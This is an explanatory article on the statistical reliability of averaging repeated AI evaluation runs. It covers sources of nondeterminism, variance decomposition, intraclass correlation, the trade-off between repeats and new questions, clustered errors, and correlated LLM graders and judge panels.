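# Statistical reliability of averaged repeated evaluations of AI models

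## What averaging repeated runs is meant to achieve

Developers and outside testers evaluate language models by giving them a set of questions, grading the answers and reporting the average score. The questions may be exam problems, programming tasks, or prompts that invite a dangerous answer. The grader may be a short program that compares the answer with a key, a person, or a second language model. The same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each task has its own success rate, maybe 90% for one and 50% for another. Evaluators therefore run each question several times and average the results.

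An evaluation has n questions, and the model answers each one in K fresh runs, called repeats. The model has a chance p_i of success on question i, and p is the average of p_i over all n questions. Testers cannot observe p_i directly because each run shows only a success or a failure. When testers are looking for dangerous outputs, p_i is the chance of a failure instead, and the arithmetic is the same.

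### Why runs differ

The most familiar source of variation between runs is deliberate random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software around it usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how spread out the probabilities are. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T). *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the agent looks up the customer's order, the top-scoring step, with probability 64% and escalates the case with probability 20%. The probability of the top step rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 45% at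 T = 2. The model computes the probabilities for each new token from the text so far, so a single early draw can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning or series of actions.

Repeated runs usually still differ when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. Horace He ran the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

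The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which is random from any one user's point of view. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks higher.

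Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this effect by running four small models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in a common 16-bit number format, and of zero in a 32-bit format. The 16-bit figure is large partly because each of the 30 answers is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's spread was about 1 point. The effect also occurs in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that agents' scores still varied from run to run at temperature zero.

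The two accounts differ on why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for the computations that produce a model's output, because repeating the same multiplication on the same processor returns exactly the same digits every time. It attributes the variation to changes in the batch. The experiments with twelve set-ups fit the second account well enough, since they varied batch size and hardware rather than timing.

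Engineers can now remove the batch effect with software that adds in a fixed order, but this software is slower. With it, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out the same, and in a separate speed test a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Outputs can still differ between processor designs even with the same model, prompt and software version, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers generally controls neither the software nor the hardware.

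Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, because doing so can change what is being measured. He gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At T = 1, its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, which is correct on every question where that chance exceeded one half, so the score rises to 75% even though the model is the same. If users will run the model at T = 1, 67% is the relevant score, and repeated runs at that temperature are the right way to estimate it.

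An agent's score also depends on the environment it runs in. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. Scores were 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some of the difference came from crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and some came from the agent using methods that needed more memory. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression, which they did not formally test, that pass rates drift with the time of day. Averaging repeated runs evens out variation by time of day if the runs are spread over different hours and days, but it cannot reveal or cancel the effect of a memory limit that is the same in every run.

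Finally, a grader can give different verdicts on the same answer. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent of the language models judging MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) still averaged four gradings from a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, when checking research papers written by AI agents.

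The grader's share of the total noise depends on the set-up. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers from each model and had a panel of three judges grade each answer three times. Generating new answers contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the same ones, which is a reason to spend money on new answers first. But the panel's majority vote had already reduced the judges' noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used single numerical scores, attributes 44.7% of the variance to noise in repeated judgments of the same item.

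### What the mathematics guarantees

Take one question and give each repeat a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean of this score, its average over endlessly many runs, is p_i. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A success lies 1 − p_i above the mean and happens with probability p_i; a failure lies p_i below it and happens with probability 1 − p_i. So the variance is

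p_i(1 − p_i)² + (1 − p_i)p_i² = p_i(1 − p_i).

The variances of independent runs add, so the sum of K scores has variance K·p_i(1 − p_i). Dividing the sum by K to get the average divides the variance by K², which leaves p_i(1 − p_i)/K. The square root of this variance is the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation the estimate would have over hypothetical repetitions of the whole evaluation.

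Two theorems turn this into a reason to average. By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean settles on that mean: the chance of its being off by more than any given margin, however small, goes to zero as K grows. That is reassuring but gives no margin for any particular K. The central limit theorem supplies one. If the draws are independent, come from one distribution and have finite variance, then the quantity

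(average − p_i) / standard error

approaches the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as K grows. About 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 of zero. Hence the normal-approximation interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In an evaluation, independence means that one run's result does not affect another's. A single distribution means that the model, prompt and environment stay the same; if the provider updates the model after the fiftieth run, the average describes neither version. Any score between 0 and 1 has finite variance, but money lost or hours spent can have such long tails that one run outweighs all the others. There must also be enough runs for the normal approximation to be good, and the central limit theorem does not specify how many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*,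 argue that evaluators with fewer than a few hundred data points should use other methods.

In the theorem, "normal" describes the distribution of the average, not of single outputs or scores. Each score is still 0 or 1, however many runs are averaged. Suppose p_i is 0.7, so that each run has a 30% chance of failing. With two repeats, the average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 9%, 42% and 49%, which is far from a normal distribution. With 100 repeats, the average has 101 possible values, and their probabilities form a nearly symmetric bell curve around 0.7.

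For the same question, one run has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.458. The standard error is 0.458/10, or 4.6 percentage points, after 100 repeats and 0.458/20, or 2.3 points, after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many runs because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of K. Reducing it to 1 point would take 2,100 runs. The evaluator doesn't know that p_i is 0.7, so they use the observed rate in the formula. An observed rate of 70% gives an interval from 61% to 79% after 100 repeats, and from 65.5% to 74.5% after 400.

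An interval of this kind is a confidence interval, a range produced by a procedure that should capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The true value is fixed, so only the interval changes between repetitions. The share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value is its coverage. When a condition of the theorem fails, coverage can be well below the stated 95%, and readers cannot detect this from the interval alone.

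### Which average?

When a test has more than one question, "the true value" can mean two things. Suppose a tester has 200 prompts that once got a model to explain how to make a poison, and the developer has since retrained the model. The tester may want to know how often the model still answers those 200 prompts. This is the fixed-set target, the model's expected score on exactly the questions in the test. Or the tester may want to know how the model will respond to the prompts that people think up next month, of which the 200 are a sample. This is the population target, the model's expected score on all questions of the kind the test samples.

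The fixed-set target and the population target can require very different intervals around the same score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a model that gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and answers each of them the same way every time. Its score on the fixed set is 50%, with no uncertainty. For the population target, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, because a comparable set of 100 different questions could have given a different score. Repeated runs do not reduce this error, since the model would give the same answers each time. Wang considers the fixed set the right target only in special cases, such as a driving-theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems.

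*New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and bases the choice between them on the evaluator's purpose. A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the results by √n. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, NIST found that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions.

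The population of questions is partly a fiction, because benchmark authors write and select their questions rather than drawing them at random. Miller calls it hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives the idea some practical meaning: conclusions about the "question universe" should generally carry over to a new test with the same spread of difficulty. Statistical formulas cannot establish whether future prompts will have that spread.

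Averaging can go wrong in three ways. First, an evaluator can estimate the wrong quantity, for example by running the same hundred questions a thousand times each and presenting the resulting narrow interval as if it held for all questions of that kind. Second, the draws can be dependent, as when a grader misreads the same correct answer on every repeat or ten questions depend on one passage of text, and the number of runs then overstates the evidence. Third, the outcome that matters can be rare or extreme. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 runs will produce none in 100 repeats about 99% of the time, and both ends of the normal-approximation interval will then be zero.

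## How much error repeated runs remove

Running 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 results, but these carry less information than one result on each of 1,000 different questions. A model usually fails hard questions and passes easy ones, so later runs on a question largely repeat the earlier results. The benefit of repeating depends on how much of the variation in results comes from the model's randomness rather than from differences between questions.

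### Two sources of variance

When an evaluator draws a question at random from the population, runs the model on it K times and averages the K scores, the result can differ from the population's average rate, p, for two reasons. The question may be easier or harder than average, so that its own rate, p_i, differs from p, and the average of the K runs may differ from p_i by chance. The chance deviation has an expected value of zero on every question, so it is uncorrelated with the question's difficulty, and by the law of total variance the variances of the two deviations add up to the variance of the result.

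The variance of p_i from question to question is the between-question variance, V_b. The luck on question i has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K, as for any average of K independent runs. The mean of this over all questions is V_w/K, where V_w, the within-question variance, is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i). The test score is an average over n independently drawn questions, which divides the variance by n:

variance of the score = (V_b + V_w/K) / n.

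Because K divides only V_w, more repeats shrink V_w/K towards zero but do not change V_b/n, which only more questions can reduce. This formula applies to the population target. For the fixed-set target, the choice of questions adds no error, so the variance is V_w/(nK), and enough repeats can make it arbitrarily small.

When each run scores 0 or 1, V_b and V_w always add up to p(1 − p), so two tests with the same average score have the same total variance for a single run and can differ only in how it is split. If a model has a 50% chance on every question, all the variance is within questions and repeats can remove all of it. In Wang's true/false example, where the answers never change, all the variance is between questions and repeats remove none of it.

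Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which p_i is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then V_b is 1/12 and V_w is 1/6. For a test of 100 questions, the formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Repeats per question (K) | Population target | Fixed-set target | All runs pooled as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
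| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |

For the population target, averaging two runs removes a third of the variance, averaging four removes half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. Miller's rule is to choose K so that V_w/K is much smaller than V_b, which here means K well above 2. Runs beyond that point barely reduce the population error, although they keep reducing the fixed-set error.

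The last column shows the result of a common mistake, which is to use √(p(1 − p)/(nK)), the formula for nK different questions run once each. With 100 questions and ten repeats, it gives 1.6 points, which is half the true population error of 3.2 and more than the fixed-set error of 1.3. An interval of 1.96 times 1.6 points on either side of the score would contain the population average in only about 67% of repetitions.

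Miller warns against pooling runs in this way. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, still recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, even though they separate the two variances correctly.

The correct calculation for the population target takes hardly any more work. The evaluator averages the K scores on each question, takes the standard deviation of the n question averages, and divides it by √n. The question averages contain both kinds of variation in the right proportion, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate V_b and V_w separately.

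The fixed-set target does require an estimate of V_w. If r_i is the observed success rate on question i, the estimate is the average of r_i(1 − r_i) over all questions, multiplied by K/(K − 1). Without that factor, the estimate would be too low on average, because r_i is calculated from the same few runs and lies closer to them than p_i does. With two repeats, it would average half the true value. To estimate V_b, the evaluator subtracts V_w/K from the variance of the question averages.

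Some evaluators instead run the whole test K times and take the standard deviation of the K overall scores. This estimates the same fixed-set error but wastes most of the data, since five runs give only five numbers. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, the variance of this estimator was about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimator.

### How many independent observations the runs are worth

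The intraclass correlation, rho, is the share of the total variance that observations in the same group have in common. Here a group is the set of repeats on one question, so

rho = V_b / (V_b + V_w).

Rho is also the correlation between two runs on the same randomly chosen question. If rho is 0, two runs on one question are as informative as one run on each of two different questions. The second run always matches the first when rho is 1.

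Dividing the correct population variance by the pooled one gives the design effect, the factor by which pooling understates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)rho.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. It equals the number of runs divided by the design effect, or nK / (1 + (K − 1)rho). In Miller's example, rho is 1/3, so ten repeats give a design effect of 4, and the 1,000 runs carry as much information as 250 independent ones. As K grows, the effective sample size approaches n/rho, which is 300 here. Repetition can therefore reduce the population variance by at most a factor of 1/rho compared with a single run per question.

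For the fixed-set target, pooling errs in the opposite direction and overstates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − rho). The pooled variance includes differences in difficulty between questions, which add no uncertainty when the list of questions is fixed. The same mathematics applies to other kinds of groups, such as several questions about one passage of text.

### Measurements on programming problems

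Real tests can be far from the even spread of difficulty assumed for convenience. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured rho for 16 models on problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. In March 2026 they collected the 100 newest problems that were free to view. They ran every model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal, at temperature 0.3. A run counted as a success only if LeetCode's automatic judge accepted the program. They excluded one problem because GPT-4.1's requests for it returned no response, which left 99 problems and 15,840 runs.

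With the detailed prompt, the median rho was 0.74, so unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of a typical model's score by a factor of at most 1.34 and narrow its confidence interval by at most 14%. The factor ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose interval could shrink by at most 23%. These figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the experimenters' control. With the minimal prompt, the median factor was almost the same, at 1.29.

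GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6% of the problems, is a fairly typical case. Its V_b was 0.188 and its V_w was 0.055. With these values, the formula gives a population standard error of 5.0 points for one run per problem and 4.5 points for five, which take five times as much computing. More runs can't reduce the error below 4.4 points.

In the same data, pooling all runs as if they were independent can give misleading intervals. For GPT-4.1's 495 runs, the pooled 95% interval is 8.6 points wide from end to end. It should be 18.2 points wide for LeetCode problems in general, but only 4.1 points wide for exactly these 99 problems. Across models, the pooled interval was a median of 2.05 times too narrow for problems in general and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

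Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 evaluations for each of three models, using the variances they had measured. The pooled intervals, nominally 95%, contained the population average in 60% to 72% of cases and the fixed-set average in nearly all of them. When the intervals accounted for the grouping of runs by problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

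Repeated runs removed so little error because models consistently solved or consistently failed most problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of problems. V_w was small because few problems had a p_i near 0.5, where p_i(1 − p_i) reaches its maximum of 0.25. The product falls to 0.0475 when p_i is 0.95 and to 0 when p_i is 0 or 1.

This result comes from one benchmark at one temperature, and both affect it. The temperature of 0.3 is below the 0.6 to 1.0 usual in work with repeated sampling, and lower temperatures generally make a model's answers more alike. V_w would also be larger on a test with more problems of middling difficulty for the model. Treating the problems as a random sample from a wider set is an idealisation, since the researchers took every free problem from one period.

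Other evaluations, especially those of agents, have found much more variation within questions. Mustahsan and colleagues ran models with web search 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that require reasoning and tools. Rho ranged from 0.774 down to 0.304, with the lowest value for GPT-4o on the hardest level. At that value, unlimited repetition could reduce the variance by a factor of 3.3. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of that level's 26 tasks, so the estimate is based on few successes. Some of the variation may also come from the set-up, because runs longer than 120 seconds counted as failures and a language model graded the answers.

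Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a V_w of about 0.11, roughly twice the median in the LeetCode experiment. The figure of 1.34 is therefore a poor guide to how much repeated runs would help with agents.

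### Repeats or more questions?

If new questions cost nothing, an evaluator estimating the population target should run each question once and use as many questions as the budget allows. In Miller's example, 1,000 questions run once give a standard error of 1.6 points, against 3.2 for 100 questions run ten times. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, with 400 runs and V_b five times as large as V_w, spreading the runs over 100 questions instead of 10 reduces the standard error by 68%. Once no new questions are available, repeats are the only way to reduce the error further.

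Good questions do cost money, though. Someone has to write them, check the answers and make sure that they have not leaked into training data. Suppose that each question costs c_q to acquire and each run costs c_r. A test with n questions and K repeats then costs n(c_q + K·c_r). For a fixed budget, n is proportional to 1/(c_q + K·c_r), so the variance of the score is proportional to

(V_b + V_w/K)(c_q + K·c_r).

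Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on K. One of them, K·V_b·c_r, grows with K because money spent on repeats is not available for questions. The other, V_w·c_q/K, shrinks because each expensive question gives a more precise result. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

K* = √( (V_w/V_b) × (c_q/c_r) ).

Zhou and colleagues derive this formula and apply it to their own data, where V_w/V_b was about 0.28. Repeating runs is worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five repeats are optimal when a problem costs about 88 runs. In Miller's example, V_w is twice V_b, so 13 repeats would be optimal at the same cost ratio.

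An evaluator needs only a rough estimate of the costs. On the LeetCode data, if problems cost ten times as much as the ratio of 88 assumes, the best K would be about 16, but using K = 5 would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If they cost a tenth as much, the best K would be 1.6, and using K = 5 would widen the interval by 9%. The formula also assumes that every question costs the same and every run costs the same, which is rarely true of long agent tasks.

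An evaluator also needs at least two runs per question to estimate how much repetition reduces error. With a single run, a question that the model always solves looks the same as one that it solved by luck, so the evaluator cannot separate V_b from V_w. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three repeats, which gives only a rough estimate. With two repeats on all 99 problems, the maximum variance reduction had a median of 1.34 and a 95% interval 0.54 wide. That is precise enough to distinguish a test where repeats are nearly useless from one where they could halve the variance.

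### Small tests with many repeats

Developers of mathematical reasoning models often run each problem 16, 64 or even 128 times and report avg@k, the average score over k runs per problem (k is written K here). The usual test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which supplies 30 problems a year. The 2024 exam has a fixed set of problems, and developers often want to know only whether a change in training raised the score on those 30. The fixed-set error is the relevant one for that purpose, and enough repeated runs can make it as small as desired.

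With so few problems, single runs are very noisy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine small models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on AIME 2024. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The improvements reported for several training methods on AIME 2024 fell within the run-to-run range of their starting model.

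Averaging a score over eight repeats (avg@8) reduces error but still leaves differences that can be mistaken for progress. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three evaluations of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, identical except for the random seed, gave avg@8 scores of 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5%. Their averages over four competition tests were only 1.3 points apart. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 16 separate avg@8 evaluations of one model on AIME 2024, with a mean of 27.7% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

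The error keeps falling as the number of runs grows. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, give standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points at avg@16, 1.2 at avg@32 and 0.7 at avg@64, which is close to the predicted halving for every fourfold increase in runs. On AIME 2025, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, kept the standard deviation below 0.4 points with avg@128.

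Aghajohari and colleagues explain their choice with the pooled formula, which overstates the fixed-set error. For their starting model, which scored 23.6%, the formula gives an error of 0.7 points at 128 repeats, well above the error they measured. Overstating the error is a cautious mistake, but for the population target, pooling understates it.

For such tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs, and Aghajohari and colleagues recommend at least 64. The right number depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The spread in *Stepwise Think-Critique* implies a V_w of about 0.1. At that level, 10 runs on 30 problems leave a standard error of 1.8 points, and 64 runs leave 0.7. Ten runs are therefore enough to confirm a gain of 10 points but not a gain of 2.

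These standard deviations all describe the score on 30 particular problems. Generalizing to other competition problems adds sampling error. The same model's results also imply a between-question variance V_b of about 0.1, so this error has a standard deviation of √(0.1/30), or about 6 points, however many repeats are run. An avg@64 score with a margin of about 1.4 points is therefore good evidence about performance on AIME 2024 but much weaker evidence about mathematical ability. When two models are compared on the same problems, much of the between-question variance cancels in the difference, so repeats can remove a larger share of the error.

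### Lowering the temperature instead

Lowering the temperature can reduce V_w without extra runs, because V_w comes from the model's randomness. However, Miller points out that this biases the score and may simply move the variance into V_b, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

If a model's p_i at temperature 1 is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the questions are true/false and it answers each with a single token, then at temperature zero it gets every question with p_i above one half right and all the others wrong. V_w falls from 1/6 to zero, but V_b triples from 1/12 to 1/4. On 100 questions, the population standard error at temperature zero is 5.0 points, the same as for a single run per question at temperature 1. Repeats could reduce it to 2.9 points at temperature 1, but they can't reduce it at temperature zero, where V_w is already zero.

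The average score stays at 50% in this example only because the chances are symmetric around one half. In Miller's other example, where the chances range from one third to one, the score rises from 67% to 75% and V_b increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With 100 questions and one run each, the standard error still falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.3 points, so the confidence interval does not reveal the bias.

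Measurements on real models show the same shift in variance. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Total noise was similar at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from the models' randomness at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The LeetCode experiment's temperature of 0.3 may therefore partly explain why repetition helped only a little there.

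The bias can also go in the other direction. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 on three mathematics tests, where models write out long solutions instead of a single token. Lower temperatures gave steadier scores but noticeably lower accuracy, so an evaluator who lowered the temperature to gain precision would have underestimated these models.

When answers are one token long, an evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can eliminate V_w without changing the temperature. The probability of the correct answer is p_i itself, so using it as the score has the same effect as unlimited repeats. In Miller's example, this removes two thirds of the population variance with one run per question. This method does not work when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning, which differs from run to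 run.

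## Samples and graders that share errors

Repeated runs on one question resemble each other because the question is equally hard every time. Errors can also be correlated among questions about the same passage, grades from the same model, or runs that went through the same faulty server.

Take K observations that each have variance σ², and suppose that every pair has the same correlation, rho. The variance of their sum consists of K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of rho·σ². Dividing by K² gives

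variance of the average = σ² × (rho + (1 − rho)/K).

As with repeated runs on one question, the variance never falls below rho·σ², and the effective sample size never exceeds 1/rho. Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If rho is 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 10, and it is 5.3 for ten observations and 9.2 for 100.

### Questions written in groups

Reading-comprehension tests usually have several questions about each passage, and multilingual tests translate one problem into many languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably miss more than one question about it. For such tests, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. Let d be a question's score minus the average score of the whole test. Then

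clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ d_i·d_j ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the questions in a group are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel. If the model tends to get them right or wrong together, most products are positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose a test has five questions on each of four passages, and a model gets every question right on two passages and every question wrong on the other two. Its score is 50%, with an ordinary standard error of about 11 percentage points for 20 questions. The clustered standard error also includes the product of the two questions' deviations from the mean score, for every ordered pair of different questions on the same passage. All 80 of these products equal 0.25, which raises the standard error to 25 points, the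 same as for four independent observations.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

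On DROP, the ordinary formula understates the standard error by a factor of three, so the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem in different languages. The correction hardly matters on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading-comprehension tests in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

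The same correction applies to safety tests. If a tester builds 500 harmful prompts from 50 jailbreak templates, each group consists of all runs on all prompts from one template. With only a handful of groups, the formula's confidence intervals tend to be too narrow.

### One grader, asked repeatedly

Having a model grade the same answer ten times removes only the part of its error that changes from one grading to the next. Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured how large that part is in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers. They used three prompts, one of which left out the reference answer. Each model graded every answer ten times with each prompt at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 gradings. Human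 annotators had already labelled all the answers.

Zhang and Martinez calculated rho separately for the correct answers and the incorrect ones. A good grader passes nearly every correct answer and fails nearly every incorrect one, each time it grades them. Over the whole set, its repeated grades would be almost perfectly correlated, but only because some answers are correct and others aren't. Among incorrect answers alone, any correlation comes from the grader's mistakes.

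If a grader has a 20% chance of passing an incorrect answer each time it grades one, rho is 0, and the majority of ten grades is nearly always right. If it instead always passes the same 20% of incorrect answers and always fails the rest, rho is 1, and ten grades are no more accurate than one.

The real graders were closer to the second case. On the 150 answers from the easier part of the benchmark, rho ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so ten gradings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Twenty gradings would raise the top figure only to 1.89, and no number of gradings would raise it above 1.99. Across both parts of the benchmark, a standard error that treated the ten gradings as independent would typically be 2.7 times too small. Larger models' gradings were no less correlated than smaller models', but none of the seven models was a frontier model,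 and the experimenters turned off extended reasoning wherever they could.

Correlated mistakes also undermine a common way of estimating a grader's error rates without human labels. A latent class model treats each answer's true label as unknown and infers the error rates from the pattern of repeated grades. The usual version assumes that grades of the same answer are independent given its true label, so ten identical grades count as strong evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted this version in 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt and part of the benchmark, and it underestimated the grader's total error rate in all of them. Its 95% intervals for the share of incorrect answers that the grader passes never contained the value calculated from human labels.

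The replacement, a beta-binomial model, gives each answer its own chance of passing, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on rho. On the easier part of the benchmark, its intervals contained the human-label value in 90% of settings, but they were about twelve times as wide. In simulations with rho at 0.75 or 0.90, it still substantially underestimated the error rate. A grader that makes the same mistakes every time is therefore hard to detect without human labels.

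In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict, and a majority vote of 11 verdicts was enough to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. But the two models agreed with each other on only 76% of the pairs. Where they disagreed, at most one model can be right, and more votes from each would not show which.

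### Panels of different models

Evaluators often combine several models into a panel, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

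Kohli recorded a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict, then correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18, independent votes, and adding more similar judges would not raise this above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the panel reached about 94%. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had voted independently. On two further sets of sentence pairs, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

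Changing the wording, the label order or the temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.94. Combining models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

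Some of this correlation comes from the items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where a judge can be "wrong" by choosing a defensible minority label. Ten annotators simulated from the human labels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation.

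A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. Kohli could identify the best judge only by comparing all nine with human labels, and their accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%. An evaluator without such labels might pick a weaker one. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check machine-made labels for e-commerce. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing model.

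### Bias survives averaging

Correlation limits how much averaging can reduce random error. Bias instead shifts the value to which the average converges. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and adding grades reduces only the variance.

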